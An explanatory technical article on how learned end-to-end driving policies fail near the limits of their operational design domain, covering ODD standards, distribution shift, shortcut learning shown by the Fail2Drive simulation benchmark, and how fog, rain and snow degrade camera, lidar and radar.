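# How learned driving policies fail near the limits of their operational design domain, and how to find, bound and monitor those failures

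## Learned driving policies and the conditions they are approved for

A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns sensor data into either a path or direct commands for steering and speed. A path is usually a row of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds. The model's inputs are camera images, the car's own motion and the route to follow, and in some vehicles also radar, lidar (laser ranging) or sound. Companies release such a policy only for some driving conditions. They state the roads, places, weather, light and traffic for which they designed the system, and engineers call this statement the operational design domain (ODD).

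A policy can drive badly inside its ODD, or close to the ODD's limits, even when every written condition holds. These cases are harder for a tester than failures far outside the ODD, which are expected. The policy fails in these cases partly because of how it learned to drive and partly because of what the ODD leaves unspecified.

### From separate modules to one trained model

For about two decades, developers built automated driving as a chain of modules. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the usual order: sensors collect data, a mapping module locates the car, a perception module finds and classifies objects, a prediction module forecasts their movements, and a planning module chooses a path for the controls to follow. Engineers wrote much of the planning as rules. They could inspect what passed between modules and replace one without changing the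 others, which made faults easier to trace.

Modular driving systems struggled with rare situations because traffic produces an effectively unlimited supply of them, and engineers could spend years adding rules for cases that human drivers handle without much thought. Many of these systems also depended on expensive sensors and on detailed maps that had to be kept current. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds that developers tune an object detector for detection accuracy but a planner for safety and comfort, so a better detector need not produce better driving, and that each stage passes its errors on to the next.

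Developers train an end-to-end model as a whole, from sensor input to plan, without the separate targets. They use the error in the final plan to adjust every part of the network, though the model may still contain recognisable stages for perception and prediction. The idea goes back to 1988, when a small neural network called ALVINN produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who write favourably about Tesla's approach, attribute the recent revival to very large quantities of driving data from customer fleets. In 2024, Tesla replaced everything between the cameras and the controls with a single network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software.

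### How a policy learns to drive

Training normally begins with imitation. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers collect pairs (s, a), where s is the situation as the sensors recorded it and a is what a competent driver did. They then adjust the policy π to minimise the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over all the pairs, where ℓ measures how far the policy's output is from the driver's action, for instance the gap in metres between two paths.

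In that formula, a situation that fills one recorded moment in a million has a weight of one millionth in the average, so the policy can handle it badly in training with almost no increase in the average loss. The loss ℓ also measures how closely the policy matches the human driver, which is only a proxy for safety. A path 30 centimetres from the human driver's can produce as large a loss on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist.

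Chen and colleagues name two further weaknesses of behaviour cloning. First, training treats each moment as independent, but on the road every action changes the next input. Small errors can therefore build up until the car is in a position no demonstration covers. Second, the policy may learn a shortcut, a cue that accompanied the right action in the recordings but was not the reason for it. For example, it may respond to a warning sign instead of the blocked lane behind it.

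In reinforcement learning, a policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Since the policy has to try unsafe actions, developers train it mostly in simulation. When Chen and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no end-to-end driving policy trained by reinforcement alone that could compete with those trained by imitation. By 2026, Nebot and Berrio Perez described reinforcement learning as a common second stage after imitation. Developers gather difficult cases from the fleet, generate more synthetically, and reward wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that this can take a policy past the human level, because the reward encodes safety directly. Their argument is more convincing for situations in the training set than for those that no fleet recorded and no engineer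 thought to generate, and a badly chosen reward or an unrealistic simulator weakens it in both cases.

Vision-language-action models are a newer family of driving policies. Developers take a model already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it further on driving data to output a driving plan, often with a written explanation. They hope that the model's general knowledge, such as what a ladder on the road is, will help in scenes missing from the driving data. The explanation may not describe what determined the plan.

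### What an ODD contains

The most widely used definition of the ODD comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, published by the engineering association SAE International. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road characteristics. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

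A feature has one ODD, which can contain many conditions, and the feature operates as designed only when all of them hold at once. The manufacturer sets these conditions, mostly to reflect what the technology can do, but SAE International notes that it may also set them for business reasons such as revenue or risk management. An ODD is therefore poor evidence of the limits of a policy's abilities.

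Engineers can decide what to list using the standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which sorts the conditions into scenery (everything that stays in place, including traffic lights and movable bridges), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (the moving road users and the vehicle itself). The table applies these groups to an imaginary city robotaxi, with invented values.

| Group | Attribute | Value for the imaginary robotaxi |
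|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | A mapped area of 60 km² in one city |
| Scenery | Road type | City streets with limits up to 50 km/h; no motorways |
| Scenery | Junctions | Intersections with or without signals; single-lane roundabouts |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | Roadworks that leave a lane at least 2.8 m wide |
| Environment | Rain and snow | Rain up to 7 mm per hour; no snowfall |
| Environment | Particulates | Fog or smoke only if visibility exceeds 200 m |
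| Environment | Illumination | Daylight, or night with street lighting |
| Dynamic | Traffic agents | Cars, lorries, buses, cyclists, pedestrians; no trams |
| Dynamic | Subject vehicle | Speed from 0 to 50 km/h |

ISO requires objective boundaries, so the rain limit is a rate and not the word "moderate". Numbers also let a computer check an ODD. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents the ISO categories as a template in a configuration language. The template accepts lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and speed limits up to 30, and the software rejected a definition with a speed limit of 31. BSI (2025), the British standards body, has rewritten its older ODD specification as a guide to the ISO one for users who want more worked examples.

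A restrictive ODD definition includes only the elements it lists, while a permissive one includes everything it does not explicitly exclude. The table does not mention horses, so a mounted police officer is outside the robotaxi's ODD if the table is read restrictively, but inside it if the table is read permissively. The robotaxi may encounter the officer in either case. ISO therefore distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions at the place of deployment, and states that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that occurs there.

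The car's condition is also awkward to classify. A mud-covered lens can matter as much as fog, but ISO covers the vehicle's internal condition only in an annex on a broader concept. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites an alternative scheme by Mendiboure and colleagues that makes "vehicle capabilities" a separate category.

Even a careful list of permitted conditions doesn't specify what can happen within them. Ten attributes with three permitted values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and other road users can move in countless different sequences under any one of them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that listing every conceivable driving situation is impossible and that testers can at most try to cover the essential ones.

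### Who responds when the ODD ends

SAE International's J3016 taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (no ODD limits). At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, a human supervises constantly, decides when using the system is appropriate, and takes over immediately when it is not. The human must also notice when the vehicle leaves the ODD, because under J3016 only features at Level 3 and above are expected to monitor and enforce their own limits.

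Much end-to-end driving happens under this arrangement. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can take a car to a chosen destination through city traffic while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. Some in the industry call such products "L2++". SAE International rejects qualified and fractional levels because they blur how the driver and the system divide the driving, which the levels exist to define.

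In driverless operation at Level 4, nobody in the car has to respond. The system must detect that it is about to leave its ODD and perform the fallback, which ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stop such as one on the road shoulder. It may request advice from a remote assistant, but it does not rely on that person to drive. Level 3 falls in between: a person may stop watching the road but must take over when the system requests it, and the request must come early enough for the person to react.

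When an ODD ends is partly a matter of judgement. J3016 gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature that requires visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues using its map and the car ahead until they return. When they fade again for longer, the feature prompts the human to take over. The levels also assign roles without guaranteeing that anyone fills them. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still, by definition, the person who must respond to a takeover request.

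### Three sets that do not coincide

A test engineer has to distinguish three sets that diagrams of a safe system tend to show as one shape. The written ODD, O, is the set of conditions in which the company permits the system to drive. The range of the training data, D, is the set of situations for which the policy had a reasonable number of examples. The region of good performance, G, is the set of situations in which the policy meets a chosen driving standard.

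Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three reasons why a traffic-sign detector built for Europe might miss a sign. The sign may be outside the detector's ODD, as a Chinese sign would be. It may be a European sign that is inside the ODD but appears in so few training images that the detector never learns it. Or the developers may have chosen the training settings with the best overall score, and the detector trained with those settings happens to miss that sign.

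The same gaps exist for a whole driving policy. Suppose the imaginary robotaxi drives down a permitted street at noon in dry weather. A crane lorry stands beside the lane, with a steel beam hanging from it across the lane at windscreen height. The road surface is clear, the lane is wide enough, and lorries are on the list, so every row of the table is satisfied, but the training data contain no hanging beam. The situation is in O and outside D, and nobody knows whether it is also outside G until somebody tests it.

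Some mismatches would remain even with more data. Even if the recordings include thousands of turns with a cyclist coming up on the inside, the version of the policy with the best average score may still misjudge some of those cyclists. The turns where it does so are in O and D but not in G.

Other gaps are harmless. A fleet that records whatever its human drivers meet will record snow, and the resulting policy may drive acceptably in a light flurry even though the company has excluded snowfall. The company loses some trips, but nobody is endangered as long as the car stays parked when it snows. A policy may also cope with a street layout or a type of van that is absent from its data. Learned driving would be useless without this generalisation, but it also makes D an unreliable guide to G.

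Engineers call the difference between training and operating conditions distribution shift. Let x be the sensor input and y the right response. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the right response to each input, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In a concept shift, the same input calls for a different response. For example, most American cities allow a right turn at a red light, but New York City generally forbids it. In a label shift, the range or frequency of responses changes, as when a new kind of road user appears.

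Distribution shift can occur while the car is within its ODD, because an ODD limits which conditions may occur but not how often or in what combinations. If the robotaxi's owner changed the zone row to a second city, the car could still satisfy every other row but encounter rain on five times as many evenings and twice as many cyclists. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore treats "in-ODD" and "in-distribution" as separate requirements for the inputs of a learned component.

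A longer list of attributes helps only to a limited extent. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land using cameras, points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Engineers would likewise have less need of a learned driving policy if they could write down everything that matters about a street.

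For testing, the edge is wherever these three sets differ. Some of it follows the written limits, such as the onset of snow or the last mapped street, and some runs through the middle of the ODD, as with the hanging beam at noon. The dangerous region is inside O but outside G, where the car is allowed to drive but the policy drives badly. Engineers can read O in a document and search D in a database, but they can learn G only by testing. The company then has to decide whether the test results support the boundary it wrote.

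ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm that arises from a system's limits when nothing has broken. The older ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. If the robotaxi hits the beam with its cameras, brakes and computers all in working order, the collision falls under ISO 21448.

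## Failures in unfamiliar situations

The failures that engineers find in a policy depend on the situations they test it in. For years, researchers compared end-to-end models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on routes with the same objects, road users and events as the training data. A policy may do well on such routes because it has learned to avoid obstacles in general, or because it has memorised how CARLA lays out roadworks.

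*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a benchmark to tell these explanations apart. It changes familiar situations in one respect at a time and measures how much worse each policy drives.

### Pairs of routes that differ in one respect

Fail2Drive has 200 routes, averaging 219 metres, on a simulated 100 km² map called Town 13. The routes are grouped into 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair follow the same stretch of road with the same traffic, but one is standard and the other is altered. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on the standard route, and a deer crosses it on the altered one. If a policy brakes for the pedestrian but hits the deer, it probably failed because the animal was unfamiliar.

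Keeping the place constant matters because an unfamiliar map can lower a score by itself. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) trained a driving model with and without data from Town 13. The model scored 28.6 on long routes there with the data and 13.4 without it, although the smaller training set was also less varied.

The alterations fall into 17 new scenario classes. Some add things a policy should ignore, such as roadworks beyond the edge of the road or a picture of a child on a bus stop. Others require the policy to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle or slow down for one. The rest call for behaviour that CARLA's standard data rarely contain, such as waiting in front of a road closed in both directions.

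The tests covered seven learned models, with three runs each. TCP and SimLingo use a single front camera, while UniAD, HiP-AD and Orion use six cameras. TransFuser++ combines cameras with lidar. SimLingo and Orion are vision-language-action models. PlanT 2.0 has no sensors and plans from a list of objects and their true positions, which the simulator provides. Researchers call this information privileged because no real car has it.

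To check that the routes could be completed, the researchers also tested a rule-based expert with privileged information. It succeeded on 97.0% of the standard routes and 95.3% of the altered ones, so impossible routes cannot explain the learned models' failures. However, the result is poor evidence that hand-written rules generalise, because the researchers had extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios.

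They report two scores. The success rate is the share of routes that a policy completes without a counted infraction. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. For single scenarios they mostly give the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b), which ranges from 0 to 100 and is zero whenever the success rate is zero, even if the car covered most of the route.

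### How far success falls

All seven learned models did worse on the altered routes.

| Model | Success on standard routes (%) | Success on altered routes (%) | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 7.7 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 8.7 | 24.0 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 14.0 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
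| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 17.4 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 27.0 | 31.8 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The 22.8% average fall in Gerstenecker and colleagues' summary is relative to the standard score. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the formula as 100 × (M_altered − M_standard) / M_standard, where M is the score being compared. SimLingo, for example, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, which is a fall of 24.3 percentage points but a relative fall of 30.6%. The average fall across the seven models is 15.0 percentage points, so reading 22.8% as percentage points overstates it by about half.

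Failure rates are more informative than success rates for a safety decision. SimLingo's failure rate more than doubled, from 20.7% on the standard routes to 45.0% on the altered ones. PlanT 2.0's nearly tripled, from 15% to 42%.

Relative changes are also misleading when the starting score is low. UniAD's combined score for steering round obstacles rose by 84.2% on the altered routes, but only to 13.0 out of 100. The researchers therefore limited their closer analysis to the four models that scored above 70 on the standard routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. Scores for single scenario classes also call for caution, because the 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes. Each class has about six pairs, so a score of 0 or 100 describes only a handful of routes.

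Newer models succeed more often than older ones on both familiar and altered routes, but they still do much worse on the altered ones. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++, had a success rate of 93.3% on familiar routes and 70.7% on altered ones. The rates for another model, BridgeDrive, were 95.0% and 75.0%. Both models did better on the altered routes than any of the seven older models, but their success rates fell by 24% and 21% in relative terms, close to the average for the older models.

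### Closed roads and people in the lane

Scores fell most when a policy had to do something it had rarely or never seen in training. The combined score of the four stronger models fell by 53.6% on average in these scenarios.

In one scenario, lorries, vans or hay bales close the whole road. The car should stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7%, but it did not stop reliably. In one run it detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed and hit it. PlanT 2.0 lost the most, 69.5%, although it receives object positions without detection error.

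A harder version puts a large wall across the road. In four cases out of five, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. All four models' combined scores fell from about 100 to zero, and no run succeeded. SimLingo planned a path along the photographed road and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture. When it did react to a wall, it tried to change lanes and crashed.

Few drivers will ever encounter a wall printed with a photograph of a road, and it is understandable that a camera-only policy would misread one. TransFuser++ also uses lidar, which detects a printed wall as well as a plain one, but it did not react to the printed wall either.

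In another scenario, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car. The car should follow slowly or overtake carefully. The models often came too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it collided in 87% of runs. SimLingo's written commentary often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake, with mixed results.

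These figures are harder to interpret than the rest because the standard twin of a closed road, a wall or a group of walkers is an empty road, where a policy scores nearly 100 by keeping to its lane. The fall in score therefore reflects both the unfamiliarity of the situation and its greater difficulty. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow a vehicle does not carry over to pedestrians, but to show this they would need a twin route with a slow vehicle in place of the walkers. The results do support the weaker conclusion that the policies lack a safe response to people walking in the lane.

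### Obstacles in plain view

The models steered around obstacles poorly even on standard routes. When the obstacle changed, the combined score of the four stronger models fell by a further 33.6% on average.

The worst results came from obstacles built from objects not normally found in CARLA's road scenarios. TransFuser++ reached a combined score of 22.78, and the other three models scored below 12. The obstacles were large and clearly visible to both camera and lidar. In one example, the lidar data show the object in the lane, but TransFuser++ predicted no bounding box for it and drove on. Many of these objects come from the same collection as CARLA's usual ones, so an unfamiliar visual style is unlikely to be the cause. The models seem to have learned to avoid specific things (cones, warning signs, standard vehicles) rather than any occupied space.

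Changes to roadworks show that driving policies can depend on single cues. When researchers removed the main warning sign from roadworks in the CARLA simulator, the combined score of TransFuser++ fell from 33.15 to zero. The score of SimLingo, which has no lidar, fell only from 75.74 to 56.12, and the researchers infer that TransFuser++ had learned the lidar outline of CARLA's roadworks. PlanT 2.0 is a clearer example, because TransFuser++ scored poorly even with the sign in place. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the standard roadworks and zero when the cones were removed, although the large warning sign still blocked the lane.

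A parked car at an odd angle caused smaller losses. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often detected the car at the angle CARLA normally uses, whatever its true angle. TransFuser++ sometimes got past it anyway, because the manoeuvre needs only a slight change of path. Crashes can also follow correct detections, so the outcome of a drive doesn't reliably show whether the detection was correct.

### What held up

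The four stronger models were much better at slowing down for something unfamiliar ahead. Their combined score fell by only 7.2% on average when an animal replaced the pedestrian, the car in front braked without brake lights, or a texture covered part of a stop sign. The altered stop signs did not affect three of the four. The fourth, SimLingo, had stop-sign infractions in 33% of runs, up from 6%, because it stopped for the signs but too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

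An animal's shape still affected whether the policies responded correctly. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. Patterns in the training data also affected performance. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the right of way from the policy's car, and SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 crashed more often when an ordinary car did so.

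The models were also fairly good at ignoring irrelevant objects, and their performance fell by only about 4% on average. HiP-AD improved slightly, while SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% more slowly past the objects. PlanT 2.0 swerved fully for roadworks in a neighbouring lane and for a mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone would stand in CARLA's roadworks.

Braking for something ahead generalised best to unfamiliar situations, followed by steering round it and then waiting at a closed road. One plausible reason is that many different events in the training data end in braking, whereas the data contain only a few kinds of avoidance manoeuvre and almost no long waits.

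### Shortcuts

To find out which cue a policy relies on, which benchmark scores cannot show, a researcher has to change one input and see whether the plan changes. This is laborious with camera images but easy with a list of objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues designed PlanT 2.0, which takes such a list as input, for this purpose. Trained on about 500,000 samples of driving by a rule-based expert, it became one of the best learned planners in CARLA. The researchers then edited its inputs to test which cues it relied on.

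PlanT 2.0 planned the same swerve whether roadworks were in the car's lane, in the opposite lane or at the side of the road. When the cones were deleted but the warning sign was left in place, it planned to drive straight on. Every lane closure in its training data had cones, so reacting to cones always produced the right plan, and nothing in training favoured a rule based on which space was free.

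The researchers then rotated the car on the spot, in front of roadworks with oncoming traffic. When the car pointed straight ahead, PlanT 2.0 planned to wait. When it was rotated by about 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed in all four situations they tried, although the oncoming traffic was still there. The expert had started to turn out only when the road was clear, so in the recordings a turned car always meant a clear road, and the policy used its own heading as a signal that it could go. A real car with this shortcut could start overtaking by mistake and then continue into oncoming traffic.

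De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine had already described this kind of error in 2019, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, and called it causal confusion. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy with the light in view can learn to brake whenever the light is on. It then copies the recordings very well, but it has no reason to start braking, since the light only comes on afterwards. Without the light in view, a policy has to learn from the road, so extra information can make a policy worse.

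In the same year, Codevilla, Santana, López and Gaidon described the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. A car waiting at a red light is stationary for hundreds of consecutive frames, and in nearly all of them the driver's next action is to stay put. A policy that receives its own speed as an input can learn to stay stopped whenever that speed is zero, and then it does not move when the light turns green. They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image.

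Later work shows that a planner can still rely on misleading cues after one is removed. In preliminary experiments with PlanT 2.0, adding the car's current speed as an input lowered performance through causal confusion, so Gerstenecker and colleagues left it out. The planner still relied on a misleading cue from the car's heading, and without the speed input it appeared to use the speed limit as a proxy for the car's speed. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h, the planned stopping point moved closer to a pedestrian crossing the road. A car that was already moving slowly might then brake less, or even accelerate, to match the pattern learned in training.

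The stationary car of 2019 and the policies that drive into closed roads fail for a similar reason, although the first fails to move and the others fail to stop. Each policy does what usually came next in its training recordings.

### No learned habit of stopping when unsure

A human driver who cannot make sense of the road ahead usually slows down. A policy cannot learn this by imitating CARLA's expert, because the expert is a rule-based program with complete information. Its recordings contain many stops, but none caused by uncertainty about the scene. When the input is unfamiliar, the policy must still output a path, and the most common path in the data follows the lane.

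The data also lack moments of serious danger, because developers normally keep only successful drives. PlanT 2.0 often kept accelerating after a collision, sometimes into further ones. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in SimLingo's training data. Situations a fraction of a second from a collision were rare in that data but frequent when SimLingo was driving. Collisions caused about 80% of SimLingo's failed routes on Bench2Drive, a standard CARLA benchmark.

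The researchers tried to fill the gap by training on SimLingo's own mistakes. In one set of runs, SimLingo drove until it crashed or broke a rule. The researchers stored the moments before the failure, labelled them with a plan that might have prevented it, and then had an expert program demonstrate the recovery. In another set, software continually predicted how the traffic would move over the next short period. The expert took over when braking on the planned path would no longer prevent a collision but some other manoeuvre would. This produced about 51,000 new training samples.

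After this training, the combined score on Fail2Drive's new-behaviour scenarios rose from 31.2 to 62.0. The policy succeeded on 80% of the closed roads, although its training included no fully closed roads. It seems to have learned something more general than a response to one kind of scene, which is evidence that the earlier failure to stop was partly due to the training data.

The remaining results limit that conclusion. The policy succeeded on only 20% of the walls, and in one failure it reacted at close range and did not brake hard enough. It succeeded on 30% of the unfamiliar obstacles that required steering. Its score for ignoring irrelevant objects fell from 86.8 to 80.7, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the policy had become too cautious near roadworks and ran out of time. A policy that stops more readily when something looks odd will also stop for some harmless things. Across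 all altered routes, success rose only from 55% to 63%.

An external check can make the car stop, but the situation requires more than stopping. *AutoAgent0* added rules that rejected unsafe plans to a policy called SparseDriveV2, leaving its weights unchanged. Collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%, because a car that can only brake often gets stuck. Better object detection raised the success rate to 74.0%. A planner that could propose other manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing round the obstacle, raised it to 83.4%, but with some additional collisions. Which version is safest depends on whether a stationary car endangers anyone, which the success rate does not measure.

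### How much to blame on perception

A planner can fail in unfamiliar situations even when it is given correct object positions. PlanT 2.0 receives true positions, yet its performance fell by 31.8% on the altered routes, the largest relative fall of all seven models. It ended below TransFuser++, which has to detect everything from its sensors. Such failures are commonly explained by the system not recognising what was in front of it, but if that were the main problem, PlanT 2.0 should have lost little.

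PlanT 2.0 does not receive every object, which weakens the argument. According to its published description, the input includes pedestrians only while they are moving, and static objects only if they belong to roadworks. A group of pedestrians who stop could therefore drop out of the input, and a wall or a hay bale might never have been in it. The version in Fail2Drive swerved for a mailbox, so it must have received some other objects, but the published descriptions do not make clear which ones.

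We can most safely attribute a failure to how the planner uses its information when the object was certainly in its input. Lorries and vans are in the input whenever they are in range, yet PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% in the scenario where lorries, vans or hay bales block the road. Warning signs at roadworks are also in the input, but PlanT 2.0 drove at them once the cones were gone.

Other experiments support dividing the blame. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added separately programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle or waiting for a gap in traffic, to several unchanged driving models. One model, AutoMoT, succeeded on 39 of 62 standard routes, 18 of which were chosen because it drove them badly. With additional perception and a safety filter it succeeded on 41, and adding the skills raised that to 60. The developers had refined the system on some of the benchmark's routes,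 so the last result overstates its performance, but the small gain from perception and filtering alone is still useful evidence.

The skills also helped on Fail2Drive. A version that Huang and colleagues froze before working with Fail2Drive raised SimLingo's success rate, averaged over standard and altered routes, from 67.2% to 80.0%. A later version reached 95% on the standard routes and 89% on the altered ones, but they had used 68 of the 200 routes while developing it, so the earlier result is the better test of unfamiliar situations.

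*AutoAgent0*, by contrast, concludes that perception was the main remaining bottleneck in its system. Success rose from 83.4% to 90.3% when the complete system received the simulator's true scene instead of its own detections. This does not contradict the PlanT 2.0 result. The AutoAgent0 system can use better information because it has an explicit rule against hitting objects and a supply of alternative manoeuvres, whereas a planner that has learned to react to cones gains little from knowing exactly where the warning sign stands.

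The policy may still be at fault when the log shows a correct detection. A missed detection doesn't prove that perception caused the failure, since the policy might have driven on even if the object had been detected. To find out, an investigator can replay the situation with the correct object list, if the architecture allows it, and check whether the plan changes.

### Are these artefacts of CARLA?

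CARLA has few kinds of obstacle, its roadworks follow a fixed layout, and the expert that produces the training data drives past them on nearly the same path every time. A company with a large fleet records thousands of different roadworks, some without cones. A policy trained on those recordings might never learn the cone shortcut, in which case the failures would be due more to the simulator than to learned driving in general.

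Some failures do result from the simulator's design. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car. The surrounding parked cars are always arranged the same way, so PlanT 2.0 learned to brake before anything moved. But CARLA starts the parked car according to the speed of the approaching one, so early braking delayed the event. PlanT 2.0 then came within six metres of the parked car, a situation absent from its training, and planned to drive on at 36 km/h. Real streets have neither this fixed arrangement nor this speed-based trigger. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that some of their findings may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to the expert.

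Fail2Drive does not claim that its results transfer to real roads, and it limits its conclusions to controlled comparisons in simulation. Similar tests on real roads would be dangerous and expensive. The paper argues that robustness in CARLA is necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness on the road.

"Necessary" is too strong, because a policy trained on road recordings could fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial, and still drive well on real roads. But for a policy trained in CARLA, artificial graphics alone cannot explain why it passes one route in a pair and fails the other, since both routes have the same graphics. The objection that its training data were narrow still stands. Fleet data are far broader, but they also contain few examples of rare events, and a shortcut can arise whenever a cue accompanied the right action in every recorded case. CARLA can therefore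 show how a shortcut arises and how it affects driving, but not how many shortcuts a policy trained on fleet data has.

Serious failures also occur in tests outside CARLA, though these tests reveal less about the causes. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) examined DiffusionDrive, a leading planner, on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real traffic. DiffusionDrive averaged 88.1 points out of 100 but scored zero on 653 of 12,146 scenes, or 5.4%. In 448 of these scenes, the planned path left the drivable area. A zero can also mean a collision or a serious departure from the intended direction. The result shows that a good average can hide many severe errors. It does not show that shortcuts produced them, because the scenes were not altered versions of familiar ones and other road users in NAVSIM do not react to the planned path.

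*AutoAgent0* also includes a test on 280 safety-critical scenarios in a simulator with photorealistic images. DiffusionDrive succeeded in 21.0% of them and SparseDriveV2 in 48.8%. Without an unaltered version of each scenario for comparison, we can't tell how much unfamiliarity contributed to the failures and how much difficulty did.

The closest parallel to the shortcut findings comes from *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested general vision-language models on questions about real photographs of road scenes. Scores for recognising objects and for choosing the right driving action were only weakly correlated. The test also included 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes. A model that answers a fraction p of such questions correctly should get both scenes right in about p² of the pairs, if its successes on the two scenes are independent. Almost every model did worse, which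 Tang and colleagues take as a sign that irrelevant features common to both images influenced the answers. These models were not trained as driving policies and did not control a car, so the result applies only to the kind of model from which vision-language-action policies are built.

Cars on public roads have had incidents that resemble the simulated ones, but the published accounts rarely identify a learned component as the cause. Fail2Drive's percentages also can't be used as failure rates on the road. Fail2Drive uses altered situations chosen for their rarity, and a 55% success rate on them doesn't measure how often a car would meet one.

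## Failures in bad weather, poor light and new places

Fail2Drive puts unfamiliar objects in front of sensors that work normally. In bad weather, sensors record less of even familiar objects. A new city changes the scenery and sometimes the traffic rules. Companies name most of these conditions in their ODDs, but a policy can drive worse long before it reaches a written limit.

### What weather and light do to each sensor

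Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, added simulated fog of three densities to 666 CARLA scenes. For the cameras, they calculated the brightness I of each pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. As d grows, t shrinks towards zero, and the fog's even grey replaces the object's light. Visibility is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, or about 3/β. When visibility is 50 m, a car 25 m away keeps 22% of its contrast.

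A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo weakens with e^(−2βd), where β is the fog's attenuation coefficient and d is the distance to the object. At 25 m, the echo has 5% of its clear-air strength. In the densest simulated fog, the lidar recorded almost nothing beyond about 36 m. Where the droplets reflect more light than the object behind them, the lidar records a point in the fog, at the wrong distance.

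Automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet, and fog barely weakens them. But radar gives a much coarser picture, and reflections from walls or barriers can produce ghost objects.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews many other causes of poor sensor data. The table combines that review with basic optics.

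| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur or hide patches of the image | Shorter range and fewer points | Water on the sensor's cover weakens the signal |
| Snow | Flakes hide objects; settled snow hides lane markings | False points from flakes, hidden objects, weaker echoes | A build-up on the cover weakens the signal |
| Glare or low sun | Bright areas saturate and lose their detail | Little effect | No effect |
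| Darkness | More noise, and more motion blur from longer exposures | Little effect, since lidar supplies its own light | No effect |
| Dirt | Hides part of the image | Blocks part of the field of view | Weakens the signal |

Snow is hard to simulate well. According to *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), simulations mostly model flakes in the air and leave out the snow that settles on cars and roadsides and changes their shape. The paper also cites real recordings in which lidar systems detected up to 50% fewer vehicles in heavy snow. The recordings used several lidars, so snow may not explain the whole loss.

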